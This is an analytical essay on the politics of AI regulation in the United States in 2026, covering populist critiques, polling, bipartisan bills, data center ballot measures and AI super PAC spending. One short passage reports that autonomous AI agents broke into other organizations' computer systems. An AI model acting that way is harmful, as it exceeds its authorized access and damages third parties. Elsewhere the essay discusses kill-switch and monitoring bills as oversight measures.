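Sanders and Hawley disagree about what people lose when they lose a job. The main complaint in the Sanders report is about who gets the money. According to the report, productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370% since 1973, while the average worker's real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week. If that is the problem, taxing the owners and sharing the proceeds would solve much of it. Hawley rejects that answer in a 2026 op-ed, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*: "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem." He thinks work has a value that a government check cannot replace.

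Both sides also say that a few rich men have too much power. Hawley wrote that Big Tech wants "technocratic oligarchy", and Sanders uses almost the same word. Bannon said in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* that "the tech bros run the deal" and that the question was whether the American people would run it instead. Jon Stokes, the technology writer who wrote the article, concludes that the populist right and the left have a common enemy in a small group of billionaires. He adds that both sides treat these men as a bloc, although several of them are feuding. Another difficulty is that Sanders's list begins with Musk, whom most Republicans like.

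The right and the left make the most similar accusations about harm to children. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat, wrote the GUARD Act, which would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit children sexually or encourage them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 in April 2026, so the two parties agreed on a remedy, at least within the committee. Hawley complained that the bill had still not reached the Senate floor and blamed pressure from the tech companies.

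The left and right reach similar conclusions about catastrophic risk through different reasoning. In the summer of 2026, groups of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organizations' computer systems. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that these "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger, and that testing by the industry was not enough. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Bannon told Blaze Media that "we are summoning the demon", and he meant it at least partly literally.

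### Where they share only a target

Religion is central to much of the right's case but largely absent from Sanders's. Bannon objects that people are taking over a role that belongs to God. The conservative activist Rachel Bovard worries that chatbots could open "portals" to evil. She calls transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to escape the limits of human nature, "an existential threat to human dignity". Hawley also attacked transhumanism at the 2025 conference, saying that transhumanists reject the worth of ordinary people and that AI "threatens the common man's liberty" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025).

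A secular progressive can hold none of these religious beliefs and still agree with Hawley that machines should not replace people. But their reasons affect which laws each side would accept. Someone who thinks the problem is low wages may be satisfied with a tax, and someone who worries about dangerous failures may be satisfied with safety tests. Neither would satisfy someone who thinks building such a machine is a sin. Bovard's position is milder. She welcomes AI as a tool in medicine and research but objects when it substitutes for human relationships or knowledge.

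The right and the left make opposite complaints about political bias in AI. Stokes complains that the big companies' chatbots are "woke" and says that Google's Gemini would not draw white people when it launched. Democrats in several states have tried to hold developers responsible for AI systems that discriminate. Cruz called such state laws an attempt to "mandate woke AI". A company that changed its model to satisfy one complaint would strengthen the other, as social media platforms did when they removed posts.

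This is probably why the bills with sponsors from both parties deal with children and catastrophic risk, and leave out bias and human dignity.

### What voters of each party think

Most Americans were uneasy about AI by the autumn of 2026. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said it was developing "too fast" (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In a September Rasmussen Reports poll, 64% of likely voters said the government needs to regulate AI, while 26% wanted to leave it to the free market (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*).

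Democrats and Republicans differed more over how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September.

This gap appears to be new. In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2025 about half of each party felt that way. Pew and YouGov asked different questions, and "very serious" is a higher bar than "more concerned than excited", so the sizes of their gaps are not directly comparable. But Republicans have gone from being the more worried party to clearly being the less worried one. The Axios Harris polls found that opinion of AI companies split in the same direction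 between 2024 and 2026.

Voters know little about the people who run the leading AI laboratories. In a survey of 1–5 October for Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), 65% were unfamiliar with Altman and 83% with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Opinions of better-known men differed by party. Musk's net favorability was +31 points among Republicans but −20 among all Americans, while Zuckerberg's was −12 even among Republicans. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked on 13 November only about "the leaders of major AI companies", so its results cannot distinguish a Republican who is thinking of Zuckerberg from a Democrat who is thinking of Musk.

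Pollsters disagreed about which party voters trusted more on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge, while Rasmussen found a "significant advantage" for Democrats, and Navigator had Democrats ahead of Trump and the Republicans by 32% to 23%. A likely reason is that many voters had not made up their minds. In Navigator's survey, 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. When so many people have no settled view, small differences in wording or sampling can change which party leads. Partisanship among pollsters does not explain the difference, because Navigator is aligned with the Democrats but Rasmussen is not.

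### Trump as a party cue

Undecided voters are the most likely to take cues from their party's leaders, and Republican voters have received a strong one. On 4 September 2025, the day of Hawley's speech, Trump sat beside Zuckerberg at a nearby event, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*.

In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human survival. Trump replied on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In doing so, he invited Republicans to treat fear of AI as another attack on him. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Solender (2026) reported both statements in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol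 Hill*.

Navigator's surveys show what happened to Republican opinion of AI around that time:

| Republicans' view of AI | December 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 55% | 47% | 54% |
| Unfavorable | 38% | 48% | 39% |

Between the last two surveys, Trump also held a White House meeting with technology executives and argued that AI companies should "self-regulate". Republicans may have been following their president, but the recovery has other possible explanations. Opinion also improved among Americans as a whole, though by less, and it improved even more among men aged 55 and over. The alarming news of September may have faded. In addition, 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the order Trump signed at the time, which renamed AI "Super Intelligence".

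The signal from party leaders was weaker in July 2025, when Republican senators defied the industry without having to defy Trump. Cabinet members and White House advisers had supported Cruz's ban, but Davis said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. After the vote, the White House said Trump fully supported the bill without the ban.

The signal to Republicans to oppose AI regulation may be weakening again. By December 2026 the White House's new AI task force had given frontier AI companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the administration already required, in effect, its approval before a company released an advanced model. Republicans who want regulation can now cite the actions of Trump's own officials. In the same week, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, argued that his party should answer voters' worries about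 AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028.

### China as a rival enemy

Trump also wrote in his "HOAX" post that China's president, Xi Jinping, would let nothing stand in the way of AI. This gives conservatives another enemy, China, against which American AI companies look like national champions.

A Politico poll in September 2026 found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk if it might then fall behind. Trump's voters were particularly likely to put a high priority on staying ahead of countries such as China (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). So a Republican can believe AI could destroy humanity and still oppose restraining the companies that build it.

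In 2025, the industry and its allies argued that regulating AI would help China. When Cruz's proposed ban on state AI laws failed, the head of the American Edge Project, a group backed by Meta, said that China would be "the one that benefits". Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, said that the ban would stop "blue states" from handing the future to the Chinese Communists. In Republican speeches about opioids, China and the Mexican cartels had similarly replaced Purdue as the villain.

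Competition with China does not always help the companies. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation said that all conservatives wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so". A company also loses this protection when people suspect it of helping China. In December 2026 members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at hearings about the diversion of its chips to China. Huang said he had not known about the diversion. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, accused him of "very willful blindness", and Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, said he had lied to Congress. Nvidia is not a frontier AI company, but the hearings show that concern about China can unite the parties against an American technology company as well as divide them.

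### Who sponsors the AI bills in Congress

After the employees' warnings in September 2026, members of both parties rushed to propose AI bills or revive old ones. Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote on their bill for a federal program to test and monitor advanced AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill with Moran that would require companies to build in a human-operated "kill switch". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing a similar one.

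None of this produced a law. Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the election, although some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

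The table lists the lead sponsors of the main proposals. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Blumenthal | Hawley | Create a federal program to test and monitor advanced AI |
| GUARD Act | Blumenthal | Hawley | Punish companies whose chatbots harm children |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan | Obernolte, Scott Franklin | Set uniform national rules on audits and incident reports |
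| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | None | Set up federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | None | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs | Celeste Maloy | Put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions |

In July, Obernolte was the lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, and its supporters said that uniform standards would prevent a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Trahan's revised version lets states keep stronger laws, and Obernolte is no longer formally on it, though the two are still talking. Preemption may therefore have been a condition of his support. If so, that condition is hard for Democrats to accept, because protecting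 state laws has been the firmest point of agreement in the alliance against AI companies since July 2025.

Maloy, from Utah, is an exception. She has put her name to the SAFE AI Act, which would let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the new proposals. The Hawley bills are also evidence that some populist Republicans will support regulation as well as attack the companies. But the same few names recur, and a bill with one sponsor from each party can still lack the support of most members of either party.

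Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep AI bills off the House floor. Trump can still veto them, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans who have not yet sponsored any. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that this favors light regulation, because nothing else would get past the president.

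## The 2026 elections: candidates, AI money and data center votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in Piqua, a city of about 20,000 people in western Ohio, approved a ban on data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI models run. They also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's plan to build a $1 billion data center there, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. On the same day, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate election against the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted. Brown had called Husted "the face of data centers", according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

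A Republican in Piqua could vote for the ban without helping any Democrat, but voting for Brown meant helping the other party win a Senate seat. The election therefore offers a rare comparison of how people acted on data centers with and without party loyalty at stake.

### The local measures

Piqua's ban was one of 41 local measures on data centers that day. Voters chose to limit development in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, such as zoning changes or declarations of support. So a habit of voting yes on local questions, or of voting no, can't explain the result.

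Ten states held these votes. In nine of them every measure went against data centers, and the tenth, North Dakota, had only one measure.

| State | Measures on 3 November | Decided against data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 21 | 21 |
| Illinois | 7 | 7 |
| Maine | 4 | 4 |
| Kansas | 3 | 3 |
| California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, Wisconsin | 1 each | 1 each |
| North Dakota | 1 | 0 |

Harwood, North Dakota, is a mild exception, because voters there rejected an extra review for certain industrial projects, including data centers, but did not vote to invite a developer in.

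Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, and the rest had legal force. Voters approved five full bans and 12 partial ones. Many of the year's measures apply only to sites that need more than 25 megawatts of electricity. Montminy (2026) describes this threshold in *Data Centers on the Ballot* as aimed at the very largest data centers, the kind that AI companies want. McCauley (2026) found in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that voters had sided against data centers in 46 of the 47 measures decided that year by mid-November.

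Local opponents of data centers were winning well before November. In the first three months of 2026 they blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to figures in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Democratic officials did not always support them. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centers, and MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that communities across the country then turned to ballot measures instead.

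### Republican towns and Democratic towns

Some of the places that voted against data centers are among the most Republican in the country. In Adams County, Ohio, where Donald Trump won more than 80% of the vote in 2024, voters approved two measures that adopted zoning for unincorporated areas, so data centers can be built only on land zoned for them. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, rejected all four proposals to rezone land for industry. Trump won about three quarters of the vote in Wilmington's county and about 70% in Piqua's.

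The neighboring cities of Alhambra and Monterey Park are at the other end of the political scale. They are in Los Angeles County, where Kamala Harris won nearly two thirds of the vote, and both voted against data centers in 2026, one of them on 3 November.

A town can vote differently from the county around it, so these figures are only a guide, but a majority is very hard to assemble anywhere in Adams County without Republicans. The county's voters chose zoning even though many rural conservatives dislike it because it lets government tell landowners what they may build.

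### The towns that never voted

Opponents of data centers put most of these questions on the ballot, so 40 results out of 41 do not show that 98% of American towns are against data centers. In *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, Byrne (2026) counted 38 measures for the year as of September. Of these, 31 had qualified by citizen petition, and local governing bodies had referred the other seven.

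Opponents could win every data center vote in an evenly divided country, because nobody petitions for a vote in a town that is happy with its data center. Suppose developers are interested in 100 towns, and half of them would welcome a data center. Residents collect signatures only in the 20 towns where people are angriest, and all 20 vote against.

The 13 measures that asked voters to support development are a weak check on this. Some were referendums on something a council had already agreed to, and although the wording favored the developer, such referendums usually happen because somebody objected.

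A statewide vote would be a fairer test, since opponents could not choose which towns vote. Campaigners in Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts, but Montminy reports that they missed the July deadline to collect 413,487 signatures and now hope for a vote in November 2027.

Surveys are better evidence for now, because opponents of data centers did not choose the respondents. In NBC News's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center where they live, Stanciuc reports. That 76% must include many Republicans. Even if 54% of voters backed Democrats for Congress, which is a generous guess, and all of them opposed a data center, they would account for only 54 of the 76 points. The other 22 would have to come from the remaining 46% of voters, so nearly half of that group would be opposed too. If 85% of Democratic voters were opposed,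 which is more realistic, about 65% of everyone else would be.

So the choice of towns probably exaggerated the opposition, but voters of both parties do oppose having a data center near them. The exit poll question did not cover whether they object to one in another town.

### Agreement without a villain

The bans are a shared remedy in the strict sense because Republicans and Democrats voted for the same binding rule, but it is less clear whether both groups blamed the same villain.

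Trapnell reports that residents have objected to data centers because of their demand for water and electricity, the noise of their cooling systems and the land they take up. People can object to a building for these reasons without thinking that Meta has done anything wrong. Brookings argues that data centers have become a proxy for AI itself because they are the most visible part of a technology that people fear for other reasons, such as job losses. That is plausible, but local votes can't confirm it, because people may vote against a data center out of worry about either AI or the water table.

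When voters did blame someone, it was often a politician. Voters in Piqua recalled their mayor because they had no power to remove Meta's executives. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer from El Paso, who said that people in rural Texas had understood that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centers.

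Neighbors in Ohio could agree on a data center ban without agreeing on the reasons for it, whereas in the Purdue case in 2019, attorneys general of both parties blamed the same family but could not agree on a settlement. Like the time limits in the Meta settlement, a ban on sites above 25 megawatts leaves little for an official to interpret. Most of the losses fall on the developer and on the town that voted for the ban, which gives up jobs and tax revenue.

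The votes are therefore good news for anyone who wants left and right to act together on AI, but they are weak evidence that the corporate villain frame is the way to achieve this.

### Who ran against Big Tech

The frame was much more prominent in the contests between candidates, where one party used it far more than the other. The fullest count is Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), which covers 1 July to 30 October 2026. It searched the closed captions of television and radio broadcasts for technology terms near the words "paid for by", which political advertisements must carry, and staff reviewed each match. It also searched Meta's and Google's public libraries of political advertisements.

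They found such advertisements in 136 races for Congress and governor.

| Office | Races | Democratic campaigns | Republican campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 100 | 91 | 18 |
| Senate | 17 | 16 | 2 |
| Governor | 19 | 18 | 8 |
| Total | 136 | 125 | 28 |

Both sides ran them in 17 of the races. Democrats led by more than four to one overall, by eight to one in Senate races, and by little more than two to one in races for governor. The gap is probably smaller in races for governor because a Republican running for that office can promise to deal with a nearby data center without contradicting the president, which is harder for a Republican running for the Senate.

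From 2020 to 2024, by contrast, Democrats and their allies ran just two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech, according to Tech Oversight.

Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, and in its report it refers to "our victory" and urges Democrats to press on. Its search terms include "surveillance" and "kids online" as well as "big tech" and "data center", so an advertisement could qualify without mentioning AI. The two earlier advertisements had to mention Big Tech, a narrower test, so the jump from two to 136 overstates the growth since 2024.

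The report acknowledges that its researchers missed some advertisements because they could not monitor every station or any streaming service, and argues that this only strengthens the results. That is true of the total but not of the ratio between the parties. The digital search gave priority to candidates and to groups such as End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, which mostly support Democrats, so it may have missed more Republican advertisements than Democratic ones. Still, only a very large error would reverse a lead of 125 to 28.

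The content of the Democrats' advertisements matters as much as their number. Mary Peltola, running for the Senate in Alaska, said that Big Tech's data centers were pushing up Alaskans' bills. In Texas, James Talarico attacked Ken Paxton over donations from the technology industry. An advertisement in Nebraska accused Senator Pete Ricketts of supporting tax giveaways to Meta. Each message presented a company as having done wrong and a Republican as having helped it. Republican viewers who agreed about the company were being asked to vote against a Republican for that reason.

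The report argues that the message must have worked, because campaigns test their messages before spending money on them and more than 130 campaigns chose this one. But campaigns in the same party share research and consultants, so the 125 decisions were not independent. Campaigns also test whether a message wins votes, not whether it improves feelings between the parties, and this one gives Democrats another reason to dislike Republicans.

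In Texas the two parties' policies on data centers were closer than their advertisements suggested. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, called for a moratorium on data centers until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had told the state's environmental regulator on 21 September to stop issuing permits for data centers. Hinojosa still blamed him for the speed of the building boom, and she won the election. Abbott's retreat is what the coalition prediction implies, since he evidently decided that defending data centers would lose him votes. But the parties still fought over the issue, because Hinojosa could campaign on what he had allowed before September.

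### What the super PACs were paying for

Four groups spent money on the election because of AI, but they had quite different ideas about how money changes policy. Gage (2026) compares them in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute.

*Leading the Future* wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave at least as much again. Brookings puts the Brockmans' contribution at $50 million and the group's early funds at $140 million. The group has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), it aims to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push for them. Punishing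 one state legislator is meant to deter others.

*Public First* wants binding rules for frontier AI companies. Anthropic gave $40 million to the group's nonprofit arm, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave to the group's super PACs. Public First also has an arm for each party. Its founders believe that rules will last only if both parties feel responsible for them, so it set out to elect candidates from both who support regulation. This plan applies the coalition prediction to campaign spending. A company that pays for stricter rules invites suspicion, as Philip Morris did when it supported cigarette regulation, but the plan does not depend on the donor's motives.

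Guardrails Alliance takes money from employees of AI companies, some of it in small donations, and from the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. It wants candidates who accept the industry's money to lose more votes by doing so than the money can win them.

*Tomorrow Together* has the same aim but is more openly partisan. It wants the Democrats to be the party that stands up to AI companies. Its leaders are Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy.

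In terms of the common enemy game, the last two groups were trying to shrink the reward a company can offer one party for breaking ranks, since donations are worth little if they lose the candidate votes. The Anti-Saloon League did something similar when it turned the brewers' secret help for Governor Herrick against him. But the League punished wet politicians in both parties, while Tomorrow Together attacked six candidates, all Republicans. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reports that the other group went after members of both parties, though its final general election list had four Republicans and one Democrat.

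Tomorrow Together's main campaign shows how one party can attack the other over a cause that had united them. In the last week before the election, the group spent $4 million on advertisements against four House Republicans, Derrick Van Orden, Juan Ciscomani, Rob Bresnahan and Tom Barrett, who had voted in May 2025 to block state AI laws. That vote was on Trump's whole tax and spending bill, and the ban on state laws was a small part of it. Curi (2026) reports in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* that the group chose the issue after its own polling found that it worried voters more than data centers did. Nearly every Republican senator voted to remove the ban after the House vote, but sixteen months later the ban was a Democratic argument for defeating Republicans.

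Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by super PACs devoted to AI. Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million. Campaigners who complain about AI money in politics usually mean the spending by Leading the Future's side, but much of the larger sum also came from an AI company and its staff.

### How the candidates did

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future could tell other legislators that it had punished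 Bores, but the winner did not agree with it either.

In the general election it spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans the group backed in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost. A separate pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent nearly $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost.

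The table covers the general-election candidates whom Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats.

| | Leading the Future's candidates | Public First's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1 of 1 won | 4 of 4 won |
| Republicans | 0 of 3 won | 1 of 5 won |

The results differ much more by party than by which network paid for the advertisements. All five Democrats won, but only one of the eight Republicans did. You could predict almost every result from the candidate's party alone, without knowing what the candidate thought about AI.

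In one Florida race, Leading the Future, which wants light AI regulation, supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First, which wants strict regulation, supported the Republican, Scott Singer. If voters had been choosing between those two positions on AI, the stricter one could have won with a Republican, but Moskowitz won the race.

Thirteen races is a small sample, and one of the Democratic winners, Scott Wiener, was running in San Francisco, where no Republican had a chance. But the pattern is bad for Public First's plan, which needed Republicans in Congress who had won with the help of people who favor regulation. The Republican it got was Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. He is not an obvious example of independence from the technology industry, because the cryptocurrency industry also spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*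 (White, 2026).

White also explains that win rates for political money can be misleading, because a group can reach nearly any rate by choosing which races to enter. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, announced that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that, in the competitive races called by the morning after the election, cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning one. Most of that was cryptocurrency money, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

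### Ten targets, ten defeats

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance set out to make AI money a political liability. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, and so did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Gage urges caution about this "11 for 11" record because most of the targets were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats.

The two groups targeted ten people, not eleven, because both targeted Husted. The others were Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, the four House Republicans attacked over the ban on state laws, three other Republican candidates for the House (Aaron Flint, Jay Feely and Laurie Buckhout), and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

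Ten defeats out of ten are weak evidence that the attacks worked if these candidates were likely to lose anyway. Suppose each had an 80% chance of losing without any attack, and the results were independent of each other. The chance that all ten would lose is then about 11% (0.8^10). If each had a 90% chance of losing, it rises to about 35%.

The results were also not independent, because a national wave moves many races in the same direction. For example, if there was an even chance of a wave, and each target had a 95% chance of losing in a wave and a 65% chance otherwise, the average would still be 80%. But the chance of all the targets losing would rise from 11% to about 31%, and almost all of that 31% would come from the wave scenario. There was a wave in 2026, and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. They also made a net gain of at least 262 seats in state legislatures, while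 Republicans had made no net gain in any chamber two days after the election, according to Bonatesta.

Guesses of 80% and 90% are probably reasonable for most of the targets, since the groups picked vulnerable Republicans late in a campaign that was going badly for the party. They look too high for Marshall, because Kansas had not elected a Democratic senator since 1932. They also don't fit Gomez, the only Democrat on the list, because a Democratic wave can't explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance has its best claim to an effect in his race. But Gomez had come within about three points of losing to another Democrat in 2022, so he was vulnerable before anyone attacked him over AI.

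Comparing the targets with Republicans in similar districts whom both groups left alone would test the advertisements' effect better than the sweep, which can't settle the question. The two groups opposed Republicans in only seven House races, so more than 30 seats changed hands without their help. If the Republicans who held those seats lost as much ground as Van Orden and Ciscomani did, the advertisements made little difference.

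If anger about data centers helped cause the wave, treating the wave as a separate explanation hides part of the effect of AI. But that part would come from the issue itself, not from $4 million in late advertising.

### Did AI decide votes?

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says voters' opposition to data centers helped shape key races that Democrats won. The main support for this view is another question in the NBC exit poll, where Stanciuc reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

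That is a remarkable number for a subject that hardly came up in earlier campaigns, but it is weaker evidence than the 76% who would oppose a data center nearby. If 54% of voters backed Democrats, as assumed before, Democratic voters alone could account for 54 of the 56 points. The issue may therefore have influenced voters in both parties or hardly anyone except Democrats. The figure also does not show which way the issue influenced them, since a Republican who wants American companies to build faster than Chinese ones could give the same answer as a Democrat who wants them to stop. And people in exit polls can call several things a major factor, including reasons for a choice they would have made anyway.

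In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, written for the Cato Institute, Huddleston and Gardner (2026) separate AI's role in the campaign from its effect on voters' decisions and from its consequences for policy. The distinction is useful here because the evidence that candidates and donors treated AI as a major issue is strong. There is little evidence of how it affected votes, and nobody can yet say how many seats it decided.

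The consequences for policy may not depend on whether the advertisements or the wave beat Van Orden. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency super PACs' power came from lawmakers' fear of them, and the same is true of any group that works by punishing politicians. House Republicans who survived in 2026 know that Van Orden voted to block state AI laws, that his opponents used the vote against him and that he lost. They also know that Leading the Future failed to save its candidates in the close races and has more than $20 million left for 2028.

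## Arguments for and against naming AI companies as the adversary

Politicians fear losing votes for siding with an unpopular industry only while voters stay angry. People who want strict rules for AI disagree about whether to sustain that anger by presenting AI companies as villains. Much of this debate is among AI safety advocates, who worry that advanced AI could escape human control and kill vast numbers of people. They debate it on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, and in Transformer, a publication about AI policy.

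For years most of these advocates avoided the public and worked through researchers, executives and officials. Some feared that wide attention would start a race to build superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the EA Forum, says that almost no major safety organization had tried activism or coalition-building. One exception was PauseAI, an activist group that wants companies to stop developing more powerful AI.

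### The case for a villain

The case for naming AI companies as the adversary starts with the distrust that left and right already share. Brookings quotes Josh Hawley's complaint that a few companies have concentrated power to a degree "without precedent in the American experience", and Elizabeth Warren's complaint that Big Tech has too much power over the economy and democracy. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both backed a declaration in March 2026 calling for a ban on superintelligence, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026). Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that worries about jobs, surveillance and children have the same cause, "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives".

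But people who agree on the problem may already have their own solutions in mind. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), from the newsletter jasmi.news, compares "because AI" to "because China", a reason that politicians can attach to any policy they already wanted. Its example on the left is Bernie Sanders, for whom AI is a new argument for government health insurance and a tax on billionaires. A Republican who distrusts OpenAI may leave the campaign after learning that it also supports those policies.

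Supporters of the frame also argue that a named opponent mobilizes people better than an abstract risk such as human extinction. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. Human extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of the harms tested, according to the EA Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. But the trial only compared harms with each other, so it can't show whether blaming a company would have raised the score.

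A protest in San Francisco the same month suggests that naming a company is not enough to draw a large crowd. The protesters targeted Anthropic's office, and their speakers included Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI's US branch, but Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Advocates were still making hedged demands, such as that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else does. McCoy expects much larger protests about jobs, children and data centers. If he is right, people turn out because they already feel a harm, and naming a villain mainly directs their anger.

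Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement at all. He told Transformer that it would probably end up dropping extinction risk, because the demands that draw crowds, such as data center moratoriums, are not necessarily good policy. He also warns in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that respectable safety organizations would suffer from association with "perceived crackpot protesters". McCoy answers that Congress will deal with AI anyway and that whichever groups organize will shape the law.

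So far, Leicht's fear about extinction risk has not come true in Congress. Public anger in 2026 was mostly about electricity bills, jobs and children, but the main federal proposals that December, none of which has become law, dealt with the most advanced models. The summer's hacking incidents and the employees' warnings may have contributed more to this focus than McCoy's strategy did.

This last fact weakens another part of the case, the claim that pressure from both parties produces binding rules. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, another EA Forum post, argues that a broad coalition requires "ideological discomfort", noting that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. American campaigners have assembled broad coalitions. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to keep preemption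 out of the annual defense bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress did leave it out, but this was another defensive success that produced no new binding rules.

New rules also need the president's support, and a few people can change his mind. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported in May that much of Trump's movement favored regulating AI. Guardrails Alliance aims to counter this imbalance between voters and donors by making AI money "politically toxic", according to Gage. That might work on legislators who face another election, but Trump cannot run again.

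### Whether AI safety would become a left-wing cause

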